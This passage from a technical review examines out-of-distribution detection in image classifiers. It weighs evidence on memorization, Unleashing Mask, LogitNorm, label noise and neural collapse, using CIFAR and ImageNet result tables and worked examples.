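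This result makes the learning order plausible for image classifiers but does not establish it. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, only half of whose weights are trained, and involves no classes. Many atypical images might fail the separation condition. If the two closest centres are 16 units apart and ε is 1, a well-separated outlier must deviate by more than 18, but a truck that looks half like a car might lie midway between two centres and deviate by only 8. The theorem also covers only outliers in the training data, so it addresses when a network fits an odd truck, but not how fitting the truck changes the network's response to an image of a house number that was not in its training data.

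### Further training on typical or atypical images

Zhu and colleagues tested the harmful effect more directly. They took the network from epoch 60, computed its loss on the training images, and used the losses to select a small atypical set and an equally small typical set. The epoch-60 network classified all of the typical images correctly. Its accuracy on the atypical images was between 3.5% and 16.8% for CIFAR-10, and at most 3.5% for CIFAR-100. They then trained one copy of the network further on each set and measured FPR95:

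| Training data | Network | Images in each set | FPR95 after atypical | FPR95 after typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-101 | 200 | 62.1% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-101 | 350 | 55.1% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-101 | 500 | 59.3% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-40-4 | 200 | 66.4% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-40-4 | 350 | 68.6% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-40-4 | 500 | 66.8% | 52.3% |
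| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101 | 500 | 80.7% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101 | 800 | 85.5% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101 | 1,000 | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-40-4 | 500 | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-40-4 | 800 | 85.6% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-40-4 | 1,000 | 86.9% | 80.0% |

The atypical images led to a worse FPR95 in all twelve comparisons, by 4.5 percentage points on average, and to a lower AUROC in eleven, with one tie. This consistency is the best evidence for the hypothesis. However, the twelve comparisons are not independent, because the sets of different sizes probably overlap. The gaps for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 are also small, between 0.5 and 2.3 points, and two runs of the same recipe could differ by that much.

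Further training on typical images usually did harm too, which is a larger problem. The DenseNet trained to the end on all of CIFAR-10 has an average FPR95 of 42.7% in the main experiments. After further training on a few hundred typical images, the figure was between 52.8% and 60.0%. So most of the damage seems to come from training on a tiny set, whatever it contains, and the experiment shows only that atypical images add to the damage.

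The extra damage might not come from memorization either. Images that the network misclassifies have a high loss, so they produce larger weight updates than images it already classifies confidently. The atypical set may therefore have moved the weights further from a good solution. It may also have contained more images from easily confused classes, such as cats and dogs. Matching the two sets by class and stopping both copies after the same total change in the weights would remove these differences.

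### How Unleashing Mask makes a network forget

The second test starts from a finished network, which by then fits the atypical samples. Unleashing Mask (UM) tries to return it to a state like that of epoch 60, without OOD images in the training and without a list of which samples are atypical:

1. Give every weight a random score, and set to zero the weights with the highest scores in each layer. For CIFAR-10, this removes 2.5% of the weights.
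2. Run training images through this damaged network and record its average loss, b.
3. Restore the full network and train it further to minimize |loss − b| + b.

Removing weights at random should mainly affect the atypical samples, because the network's predictions for them are fragile. The loss of the damaged network then estimates the loss of a network that has not memorized them. (The printed pseudocode keeps the 2.5% and removes the rest. But a network reduced that far would be close to guessing, with a loss of about 2.3 on ten classes, whereas Zhu and colleagues report a b of 0.10.)

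Suppose b is 0.2 and the finished network has a loss of 0.05. The objective is then |0.05 − 0.2| + 0.2 = 0.35. Raising the loss to 0.15 lowers the objective to 0.25, so the gradient is reversed from normal training and the network gets worse at its task. When the loss reaches 0.2, the objective is at its minimum of 0.2. If the loss overshoots to 0.3, the objective is also 0.3 and normal training resumes. The loss therefore settles near 0.2.

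The objective fixes only the average loss, and very different networks can have the same average. For example, a network has an average loss of 0.2 if its loss is 0.01 on 95% of the training images and 3.81 on the other 5%. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for most images and has forgotten the rest. A network with a loss of 0.2 on every image has the same average, but it gives the correct class a probability of 0.82 each time and has forgotten none of the images. Zhu and colleagues expect the first outcome, and they show that networks with a small share of their weights removed tend to misclassify images with unclear outlines and busy backgrounds. However, they don't show such examples for the network that UM produces.

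On CIFAR-100, b is 1.20, which is hard to explain by forgetting only a few atypical images. Even if every forgotten image had a loss of 6 and the rest had zero loss, the network would have to forget a fifth of the training set to reach an average loss of 1.20.

UM can reduce accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues also designed a variant, Unleashing Mask Adopts Pruning (UMAP), that keeps the weights fixed and switches some of them off. Each weight again gets a score, and UMAP switches off those with low scores. Training adjusts only the scores, with the same target b for the loss. UMAP uses the pruned network for detection and the original network for classification, so classification accuracy doesn't change.

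### Gains on far OOD data, losses on near OOD data

Both methods lower the average FPR95 of the energy score in every setting that Zhu and colleagues report:

| Training data and network | FPR95, original | FPR95, UM | FPR95, UMAP | AUROC, original | AUROC, UM | AUROC, UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 42.69% | 33.29% | 30.71% | 0.921 | 0.937 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-4 | 58.47% | 40.40% | 50.23% | 0.877 | 0.917 | 0.888 |
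| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 78.46% | 74.05% | 72.21% | 0.763 | 0.762 | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-4 | 81.37% | 74.29% | 68.20% | 0.740 | 0.761 | 0.774 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 57.45% | 47.29% | 54.96% | 0.828 | 0.847 | 0.853 |

The CIFAR-10 gains are several times larger than the variation between runs, which is below two percentage points for DenseNet. UM reaches nearly the same FPR95, 33.03%, after only 20 epochs of further training. It lowers DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 94.01% to 92.80%.

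UM's benefit is doubtful on CIFAR-100. With DenseNet, UM slightly improves FPR95 but not AUROC, and it cuts accuracy from 74.86% to 64.55%. With Wide-ResNet, accuracy falls further, from 75.01% to 59.08%.

The ImageNet test used a standard pretrained ResNet-50. UM lowered FPR95 on all four OOD datasets, while UMAP had a smaller average gain. With the energy score, UMAP lowered FPR95 on iNaturalist from 49.1% to 33.0% but raised it on Textures from 49.6% to 64.1%.

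The CIFAR results show a similar split between far and near OOD data, which isn't visible in the averages. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, UM lowers FPR95 on Textures from 57.1% to 41.6%, but on CIFAR-100, the near dataset, FPR95 stays at 54.6%. When the same architecture trains on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 is the near dataset, UM makes detection worse, raising FPR95 from 82.2% to 89.6% and lowering AUROC from 0.753 to 0.661. This is probably because telling similar classes apart takes fine detail, and UM removes some of it. An engineer who expects novel inputs to resemble the training classes would have little reason to use either method.

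Zhu and colleagues used a stand-in OOD dataset to choose b, with TinyImageNet for the CIFAR networks and SVHN for ImageNet. The gains might be smaller without a stand-in dataset, although a fairly wide range of values of b beat the original network on CIFAR-10.

### Comparison with early stopping, weight decay and dropout

If UM merely prevented overfitting, standard remedies for overfitting should work as well. Zhu and colleagues compared it with three. Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy, weight decay pulls weights toward zero during training, and dropout switches off random units. These are the values of FPR95 for the energy score with CIFAR-10 as the training set:

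| Method | DenseNet-101 | WRN-40-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 38.30% | 58.47% |
| Early stopping | 37.84% | 67.61% |
| Weight decay 0.001 | 47.38% | 50.95% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 47.64% | 50.23% |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 65.08% | 63.54% |
| Dropout 0.3 | 51.23% | 52.16% |
| Dropout 0.5 | 68.17% | 52.76% |
| UM | 33.66% | 40.40% |
| UMAP | 36.11% | 50.23% |

UM is the best method for both networks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the standard remedies have limited benefits, which is accurate for the DenseNet but not for the Wide-ResNet, where a weight decay of 0.01 gives the same FPR95 as UMAP and a higher AUROC (0.898 against 0.888). The DenseNet in this comparison also starts at 38.30%, well below the average of 42.69% in the main results, which reduces UMAP's gain from 12 percentage points to about 2.

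The early-stopping row reports the checkpoint with the best accuracy. Accuracy was still improving after epoch 60, so this checkpoint comes later, and the row does not test whether to stop at epoch 60. For the Wide-ResNet, this checkpoint differs from the final network by only 0.13 points of accuracy but by 9 points of FPR95, so accuracy is a poor guide to which checkpoint detects best.

### What the Gaussian-mixture theorem assumes

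Zhu and colleagues also give a theorem in which a linear rule replaces the network. The rule separates the features of ID inputs from those of imaginary outliers. Both sets of features are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, but the ID features are centred on μ and the outliers on −μ. The rule accepts x as ID if θᵀx is positive, where the weights θ are the average of n ID samples and n sign-reversed outliers.

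How often this rule accepts an outlier depends on r = μᵀθ/(σ‖θ‖), which is large when θ points toward μ and the clouds are far apart. If r is 1, the rule accepts about 16% of the outliers, and if r is 2, about 2%. The theorem states that, with high probability,

r ≥ (‖μ‖² − σ^(1/2)‖μ‖^(3/2) − σ²t/2) / (2√(σ²(d + 1/σ)/n + ‖μ‖²)),

where d is the number of features. The term t, written |α − δ*| + ε in the original, limits how far the imaginary outliers lie from the boundary between the clouds. A smaller t raises the guaranteed minimum of r and so lowers the maximum share of outliers that the rule can accept.

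The mathematics does not involve training time, atypical samples or forgetting. Zhu and colleagues assume that an ordinary classifier behaves as if it had trained on such imaginary outliers, and that forgetting atypical samples reduces t. The second assumption restates the hypothesis. A lower maximum also does not mean that the actual error falls. The theorem therefore shows how the hypothesis could fit into an existing theory of training with outliers, but it is not evidence for the hypothesis.

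### Growing logits as a rival explanation

After a network classifies an image correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident, which only requires scaling up its logits. If the first class is correct, doubling the logits from (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) raises its probability from 0.79 to 0.96 without any new information about the image. This applies to both typical and atypical images.

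Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, found that the length of the logit vector kept growing during training for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Their remedy, LogitNorm, rescales the logits to a fixed length before computing the loss, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing their direction. With a Wide-ResNet trained on all of CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, LogitNorm lowered the average FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability over six OOD datasets from 49.52% to 15.65%. On CIFAR-100, the average fell from 79.82% to 58.49%.

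These networks were trained on every atypical sample. The fixed length of 25 was large enough for the loss to approach zero on all of them, so the method did not prevent memorization. Detection can therefore improve greatly without removing or deliberately forgetting atypical samples. Wei and colleagues did not measure how many samples their networks memorized or track detection from epoch to epoch, so their results do not directly explain the decline after epoch 60.

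Uniform growth of the logits could not by itself explain that decline, because it would leave the ranking of inputs almost unchanged. The results of Zhu and colleagues also suggest that more than uniform overconfidence is involved. ODIN divides the logits by 10,000 before the softmax, which keeps the probabilities from bunching near 1. On the finished DenseNet, FPR95 is 60.1% with the plain softmax score and 42.3% with ODIN, and 20 epochs of UM lower ODIN's FPR95 further, to 31.0%. UM must therefore change how the network responds to some inputs relative to others. Forgetting atypical samples would do that, but so would a loss floor that restrains the logits of some images more than others.

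LogitNorm does not isolate the effect of logit length either, because it also changes the features. Ding and colleagues found that LogitNorm concentrates the features in a few directions, which can reduce accuracy and make some scores work poorly. Their extended version of LogitNorm divides the logits by the average distance of the features from the class boundaries. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced the FPR95 of the softmax score from 31.7% to 13.7% on far OOD datasets. On CIFAR-100, where UM had no effect with DenseNet, it reduced FPR95 from 53.1% to 33.3%. It also helped a detector that uses distances to the nearest training features instead of logits, reducing its FPR95 on far OOD data from 24.3% to 15.2%. Changing the loss can therefore improve detection of both near and far OOD data without removing any training images.

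Pruning studies leave the same ambiguity. Zhu and colleagues found that learning which weights to switch off did not help when they used the ordinary loss, so UMAP's gain depends on its loss target. In *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) improved detection by pruning without further training. They averaged gradients over all training samples to find the weights and neurons that contribute to overfitting, then removed them. Neither method measures whether the pruned network forgets atypical samples in particular.

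To test whether memorization or the loss function causes detection to decline, an experiment could remove the samples with the highest memorization scores, train on the rest with the ordinary loss, and track detection and logit length throughout training. A control network would be trained with the same number of randomly chosen samples removed. If detection no longer declined even though the logits grew as before, memorization would be the better explanation. If it still declined, the loss function would be the more likely cause. No such experiment seems to have been published.

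### Training with wrong labels

The closest later test adds examples that a network has to memorize, instead of removing them. A wrong label contradicts the patterns in the other images, so a network can fit it only by memorizing it. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers of three architectures on clean and wrongly labelled versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a clothing dataset. Some wrong labels were mistakes by human annotators, and others were synthetic. They tested 20 detectors on each classifier, using seven OOD datasets.

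Errors in only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels lowered the median detection AUROC by more than 0.05. For the energy score, the best AUROC of any classifier was 0.913 with clean labels, 0.849 with human errors and 0.816 with the same number of uniformly random errors. For almost all detectors, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy did better than the last one, as the hypothesis predicts if memorization comes late in training.

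The harm may instead come from lower accuracy. Memorizing a correct label for an odd truck can help the classifier with similar trucks, but memorizing a wrong label makes it less accurate, and detectors are bad at telling misclassified ID images from OOD images. The softmax score's median AUROC on that task was about 0.5, no better than chance. A classifier that makes more mistakes therefore gets a lower overall AUROC even if its response to OOD images does not change. Early stopping improves accuracy when labels are wrong, so this effect also raises its AUROC.

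The changes in confidence do not match the hypothesis either. Zhu and colleagues attribute the late decline to rising confidence about OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that uniformly random label errors, the most harmful kind for most detectors, made networks less confident about ID images in general. Their results show that memorizing wrong labels is associated with poor detection, but memorizing correctly labelled atypical images may have a different effect.

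## Experiments that speed up or force collapse in the last layer

Memorization, logit growth and neural collapse progress together late in training, so one cannot tell from watching a run which of them affects detection. A more direct test is to change how far the last-layer features have collapsed and measure detection again. Haas and colleagues did this by altering the network so that collapse happens earlier, and by training networks on a loss that rewards only collapse.

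### Scaling features to unit length

L2 normalization divides each feature vector by its length, replacing h with h/‖h‖ before the final layer. All features then lie on a sphere of radius 1, so the final layer receives only their direction.

Suppose two classes have the weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and an image of the first class has the features (0.6, 0.8). Its logits are 0.6 and −0.6, which give the correct class a probability of 0.77. An ordinary network can raise this to 0.998 by making the features five times longer, (3, 4), without turning them toward the weight vector. Under normalization, lengthening the features changes nothing, but turning them to (1, 0) raises the probability to 0.88. Turning toward the weight vector lowers the loss for every image of the class, so their features gather around one direction. The network can still lower its loss by lengthening the weight vectors,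 so normalization encourages collapse without forcing it.

Haas and colleagues also point out that the class means of a fully collapsed network already lie on a sphere, because they are equally long. Normalization puts every feature vector on a sphere from the first epoch, but the class means may still differ in length at first, because the more scattered unit vectors are, the shorter their mean is. For example, two unit vectors at right angles have a mean of length 0.71.

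After 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, the normalized networks had collapsed much further than plain ones. These are averages over 15 seeds of a ResNet-18 with the DDU modifications:

| Metric (lower means more collapse) | Plain | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | 2.690 | 0.171 |
| Unequal lengths of class means | 0.124 | 0.049 |
| Unequal angles between class means | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Self-duality | 0.260 | 0.039 |

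Plain networks needed about 350 epochs to reach similar values.

### Detection after 60 and 100 epochs

Haas and colleagues compared the normalized networks with the standard DDU recipe, which trains for 350 epochs, and with plain networks trained on the same short schedule. AUROC here refers to the DDU score, with 15 seeds per row:

| Network | Training | SVHN, mean | SVHN, worst seed | SVHN, best seed | CIFAR-100, mean | Accuracy |
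|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain, 60 epochs | 0.912 | 0.848 | 0.953 | 0.824 | 89.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Plain, 350 epochs | 0.915 | 0.877 | 0.949 | 0.875 | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Normalized, 60 epochs | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.881 | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Plain, 100 epochs | 0.944 | 0.869 | 0.980 | 0.837 | 91.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Plain, 350 epochs | 0.955 | 0.903 | 0.987 | 0.871 | 93.9% |
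| ResNet-50 | Normalized, 100 epochs | 0.945 | 0.927 | 0.955 | 0.894 | 94.1% |

With 17% of the training, the normalized ResNet-18 had a higher mean AUROC than the 350-epoch baseline on both OOD datasets, and its worst seed on SVHN improved by 0.047. The ResNet-50 results were more mixed. On SVHN, its worst seed improved by 0.024, but the mean fell by 0.010 and the best seed by 0.032, so normalization made the results more consistent across seeds. An engineer who trains a single network and has no OOD examples to test it on may still prefer this consistency, because they wouldn't notice a bad seed.

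Collapse does not fully account for the SVHN results. Between 60 and 350 epochs, collapse in the plain ResNet-18 networks went from weak to nearly the level of the normalized networks, but their mean AUROC rose by only 0.003. If the amount of collapse determined detection, the 350-epoch networks should have come close to 0.938. On CIFAR-100, the three ResNet-18 results increase with collapse, but the plain networks also became more accurate with longer training.

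Normalization may help partly by changing the score. Müller and Hein found in *Mahalanobis++* that strong variation in feature length violates the Gaussian assumption behind the Mahalanobis score. Normalizing the features of an already trained network reduces that problem without any further collapse. DDU also fits Gaussians, in this case to the normalized features, so a useful control would normalize the features of the plain 350-epoch networks only when computing the score. The gain does not depend on DDU's other modifications. Haas and colleagues tried all four combinations of spectral normalization and DDU's changes to activations and pooling, and L2 normalization raised the mean SVHN AUROC by between 0.011 and 0.055.

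### Training on the collapse metrics alone

The second experiment leaves the architecture unchanged. Haas and colleagues took 15 plain ResNet-18 networks at epoch 50, when accuracy and AUROC had reached noisy plateaus, and trained two copies of each for another 20 epochs. The control copy continued on cross-entropy. The other copy trained only on the sum

L = NC1 + EN(means) + EN(weights) + EA(means) + EA(weights) + SD.

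EN, EA and SD are the metrics for equal lengths, equal angles and self-duality. The metric for the nearest-mean rule is missing because it has no usable gradient.

Both copies started at a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the earlier rate, and dropped to 0.001 after ten epochs. In the ordinary runs, AUROC had also risen when the learning rate fell, so without a control on the same schedule, the smaller updates could have explained the improvement.

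The collapse loss does not directly penalize classification errors, but it uses the labels to define the class means. Training accuracy and cross-entropy stayed fairly stable, which is plausible because tight clusters around well-separated means are easy to classify when each class's weight vector points toward that class's mean.

After two epochs, the mean AUROC on SVHN had risen by 0.038 with the collapse loss and by 0.008 in the control group. (The figure's caption gives 0.38, but the text gives 0.038, which matches the stated ratio of 4.75 between the groups.) Comparing the groups at epoch two favours the collapse loss, because its curve peaked there. The control group's best mean gain over the full 20 epochs was 0.017, which is 0.021 less than the best gain with the collapse loss.

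This is better evidence than the strong correlation over the 350-epoch runs, because each pair of copies started from identical weights. It still does not isolate the effect of collapse, because the second copy switched from the cross-entropy loss to the collapse loss, and some of the benefit could come from ending the pressure toward larger logits. Haas and colleagues also used batches of 2,048 images for the intervention models and 1,024 for all other runs, which changes the number and noise of the updates. A third copy trained on both losses together would help separate the effect of removing cross-entropy from that of adding the collapse loss.

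The six terms also changed together, so tighter clusters might improve the DDU score while equal angles contribute nothing, or the reverse. Training on one term at a time could show which property matters, but the properties tend to develop together, so training on one term might also produce the others.

The test covers one architecture, one score and one pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A gain on SVHN may not carry over to near OOD data such as CIFAR-100. The experiment also branches at epoch 50, when collapse is still weak, so its first two epochs provide little evidence about whether further collapse would help a network that has already collapsed.

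### False positives after the peak

After five epochs, nearly all the networks trained on the collapse loss were doing worse than at their peak. To examine the decline, Haas and colleagues counted false positives without using a fixed threshold. They pooled the scores of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with those of the SVHN images and counted the SVHN images among the 10,000 highest.

If three ID inputs score 9, 7 and 4 and four OOD inputs score 8, 5, 2 and 1, the top three scores are 9, 8 and 7. The OOD input that scored 8 is a false positive, and it displaces the ID input that scored 4. Each false positive displaces one ID input, so 500 more false positives mean that another 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images have dropped out of the top 10,000. This measure differs from FPR95, whose threshold depends only on the ID scores.

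False positives first fell under the collapse loss and then rose. Haas and colleagues compared this rise with the effect of over-training on cross-entropy:

| Starting point | Loss | Further training | Additional false positives, mean over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, epoch 50 | Collapse metrics | 20 epochs | More than 500 |
| Normalized network, epoch 60 | Cross-entropy | 90 epochs | 54 |
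| Plain network, epoch 350 | Cross-entropy | 150 epochs | At most 20 |

For the normalized network, the count stayed stable for about ten epochs and then rose almost steadily. Even so, ordinary training did about a tenth as much damage as collapse-loss training, over more than four times as many epochs. Larger updates may explain some of the difference, because the collapse-loss networks spent their first ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, whereas the ordinary schedules had already fallen to 0.001 by epochs 60 and 350.

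Haas and colleagues explain the reversal through two requirements that DDU places on the features. Similar images should get similar features (smoothness), and different images should get different ones (sensitivity). Together they form a bi-Lipschitz constraint: for some positive constants a and b, any two images x and x′ satisfy

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖.

Moderate collapse helps by tightening the clusters and leaving empty space between them. Complete collapse violates the left-hand inequality for every positive a, because two different photographs of trucks then have identical features. A network that no longer distinguishes trucks from each other may also stop distinguishing them from some house numbers. On this account, OOD features eventually end up inside the class clusters as collapse continues.

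The evidence for the last step is indirect. Haas and colleagues infer it because the class clusters became less variable as false positives rose. But that variability was measured on labelled CIFAR-10 images, not SVHN images. False positives would also rise if the SVHN features stayed where they were and the features of CIFAR-10 test images did not tighten along with those of the training images. DDU's refitted Gaussians would then become narrower, and some CIFAR-10 test images would fall outside them. Plotting the distance from each test image to its nearest class mean, separately for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, would distinguish the two cases.

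Haas and colleagues also found that training too long on the collapse loss hurt detection badly, even though collapse measurements were similar to those of networks trained on cross-entropy. This is stronger evidence against collapse as a predictor, because it shows that two networks can have similar metrics and very different detection. It also fits the earlier finding that the amount of collapse does not predict a given network's peak AUROC. Haas and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy, perhaps together with spectral normalization and the choice of activation function, preserves sensitivity in a way that the collapse loss does not.

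### Feature length as a score

L2 normalization discards the length of each feature vector, and that length turns out to be useful. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, normalize the features during training but use their original length as the score:

S(x) = ‖h‖.

Collapse is part of Haas and colleagues' explanation. In a plain network, cross-entropy training pushes features toward equal length, so length is a weak sign of how familiar an image is. Under normalization, the loss does not depend on length. The training gradient with respect to the feature vector h is therefore perpendicular to h, and a perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. For example, a vector of length 3 that takes a perpendicular step of 0.5 ends up with length √(9 + 0.25), or about 3.04. Features that training adjusts repeatedly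 should grow the most, and Haas and colleagues expect these to be the features that many training images share.

They tested this by grouping training images by final feature length and summing how much each group's features changed from epoch to epoch. Longer features had changed more, but this is partly true by construction, because a vector that starts short and ends long must have moved a long way. Total rotation would be more informative, since it does not grow automatically with length.

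As a score, feature length separates familiar from novel images far better after normalized training. Each cell gives AUROC followed by FPR95, for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain, 350 epochs | 0.778, 76.6% | 0.810, 66.5% | 93.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Normalized, 60 epochs | 0.974, 14.8% | 0.887, 55.4% | 92.6% |
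| ResNet-18 | Normalized, 350 epochs | 0.960, 25.2% | 0.897, 53.4% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Plain, 350 epochs | 0.858, 51.7% | 0.777, 66.1% | 93.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Normalized, 100 epochs | 0.986, 7.8% | 0.904, 49.3% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Normalized, 350 epochs | 0.961, 24.8% | 0.889, 54.6% | 94.6% |

For the normalized ResNet-18 after 60 epochs, this simple score reaches 0.974 on SVHN, compared with 0.938 for DDU in the earlier study. Normalization therefore removed information from DDU's input that was more useful for out-of-distribution detection than what remained.

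The longer schedule makes the normalized ResNet-50 worse on both datasets. On SVHN its AUROC falls by only 0.025, but it accepts about three times as many OOD images. The ResNet-18 also gets worse on SVHN but improves slightly on CIFAR-100, so how much over-training hurts detection depends on the OOD dataset as well as the network. Accuracy rises for both networks, so choosing the schedule by accuracy would result in worse detection on SVHN.

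The results for plain networks fit the explanation less well. If collapse removed useful information from feature length, a plain network should get worse at this kind of scoring as it collapses. Yet the plain ResNet-18's AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.656 after 60 epochs to 0.778 after 350. Better features in general may have outweighed the loss of information, but the comparison does not suggest that collapse was the obstacle. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require collapse.

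Normalization also helped with three other architectures trained on CIFAR-10, including a compact vision transformer, whose AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.622 to 0.920. Results were mixed for a ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Its AUROC rose from 0.657 to 0.854 on SVHN but fell from 0.635 to 0.620 on CIFAR-100, and its accuracy dropped from 46.5% to 39.9%.

*T2FNorm* (Regmi, 2024) uses nearly the same design but also scales the normalized features by a constant factor. It too skips normalization when scoring, to preserve the difference between the network's responses to ID and OOD inputs. It reports an FPR95 34% lower than its baseline.

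### Collapse under logit normalization

LogitNorm applies a similar constraint one layer later, by computing the cross-entropy from z/(τ‖z‖), where z is the vector of logits and τ a constant. Ding and colleagues argue that this is close to normalizing the features, because the lengths of the two vectors are related by

σ_min‖h‖ − ‖b‖ ≤ ‖z‖ ≤ σ_max‖h‖ + ‖b‖.

σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the weight matrix, which limit how much the final layer can shrink or stretch a vector, and b contains the constants added to the logits. The two measured lengths were roughly proportional.

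The proof of the lower bound omits a necessary condition. A ResNet-18 has 512 features but only ten logits on CIFAR-10, so at least 502 directions in feature space do not affect the logits. A feature vector along one of them leaves the logits equal to b, however long it is. Such directions matter for detection. Haas and colleagues found that SVHN features vary more than CIFAR-10 features outside the ten main directions of the training data, and that DDU did worse in every case when they fitted its Gaussians to the logits instead of the features. Logit and feature normalization may therefore treat the same OOD input differently.

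Ding and colleagues report two kinds of collapse, both different from neural collapse. In one, dimensional collapse, LogitNorm concentrates features in a few directions. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this left several singular values of the feature covariance close to zero. Full neural collapse would also leave at most nine directions of variation for ten classes, so the two can look alike in this measurement. NC1 would help to tell them apart, because features can lie in a few directions and still be widely scattered within each class. Ding and colleagues do not report NC1, so it is unclear whether LogitNorm also speeds up neural collapse.

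In origin collapse, OOD features lie closer to zero than ID features. Ding and colleagues observed this even with ordinary cross-entropy, in an illustrative network with only two features, and argue that LogitNorm encourages it. They treat it as a defect, but whether it is one depends on the detector, because feature length works as a score only when OOD features are shorter than ID features.

In their remedy, ELogitNorm, the divisor is the average distance to the boundaries of the predicted class k:

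D(h) = (1/(C − 1)) × the sum over i ≠ k of |z_k − z_i| / ‖w_k − w_i‖.

Suppose the logits are (4, 1, 0) and each pair of weight vectors is 2 apart. The distances to the two boundaries are 3/2 and 4/2, so D is 1.75 and the rescaled logits are about (2.29, 0.57, 0). If the constants b are zero, doubling the features doubles both the logits and D. The rescaled logits stay the same, so lengthening the features doesn't lower the loss, as with LogitNorm.

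Ding and colleagues expect this to prevent collapse because D can be zero in many places. LogitNorm's divisor is approximately the feature length, which is zero only at the origin, whereas D is zero wherever all the boundaries of the predicted class meet. With 512 features and ten classes, that region has 503 dimensions. Its size does not show that training moves features there. The measured singular values are better evidence, because ELogitNorm spread the variation over more directions than LogitNorm did.

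These are the FPR95 values for the maximum softmax probability under each training loss. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet:

| Training data | OOD data | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2% | 29.3% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7% | 13.8% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8% | 62.9% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7% | 53.6% | 46.9% |
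| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.4% | 26.1% | 25.1% |
| ImageNet | Near | 65.7% | 68.6% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet | Far | 51.5% | 31.3% | 27.7% |

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm are practically tied on CIFAR-10, so dimensional collapse did little harm to the softmax score there. ELogitNorm's results for individual OOD datasets average to 28.6% (near) and 14.4% (far), slightly worse than the printed averages. ELogitNorm helps more on the larger datasets and with detectors that work poorly with LogitNorm, such as ReAct. It also recovers some accuracy. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.5% with cross-entropy, 76.1% with LogitNorm and 77.4% with ELogitNorm.

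Near OOD data remains a weakness. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, ELogitNorm raised ReAct's FPR95 on near OOD data from 56.4% to 62.9%, but lowered it on far OOD data from 54.2% to 44.1%.

The same benchmark includes CIDER, a training method that rewards tight classes and large distances between them, much like the collapse loss of Haas and colleagues. Ding and colleagues compare it with cross-entropy using a detector based on distances to the nearest training features. On CIFAR-10, CIDER lowered FPR95 from 34.0% to 32.1% on near OOD data and from 24.3% to 20.7% on far OOD data. On CIFAR-100, it raised FPR95 from 61.2% to 72.0% on near OOD data and from 53.7% to 54.2% on far OOD data. CIDER changes more than how tight the clusters are, but its results give reason for caution about experiments that force collapse only on CIFAR-10.

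## Experiments that vary collapse from layer to layer

Haas and colleagues changed how far the last layer collapsed. Collapse also varies within a single network, because classes tend to form tighter clusters in later layers. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) used this variation to compare weakly and strongly collapsed features from the same training run. They then built networks in which one part resists collapse and the next encourages it. They conclude that collapse improves detection but makes features less useful for learning new classes.

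### Detection and transfer across the layers of one network

Harun and colleagues trained networks for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 127,000 training images. They took OOD images from eight datasets: CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles), ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes), NINCO (photographs that show no ImageNet class), and collections of flowers, birds, aircraft and pets. They measured detection by FPR95, using the energy score.

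Some of these images show training classes. For example, ImageNet-100 and the pet dataset both include Chihuahuas and boxers. A detector is right to accept a photograph of a Chihuahua, but this counts as an error in FPR95.

Transfer is the usefulness of a trained network's features for a new task. To measure it, Harun and colleagues froze the network and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on one layer's features to recognize the classes of an OOD dataset, such as one of 102 kinds of flowers. The probe's error rate is the transfer error.

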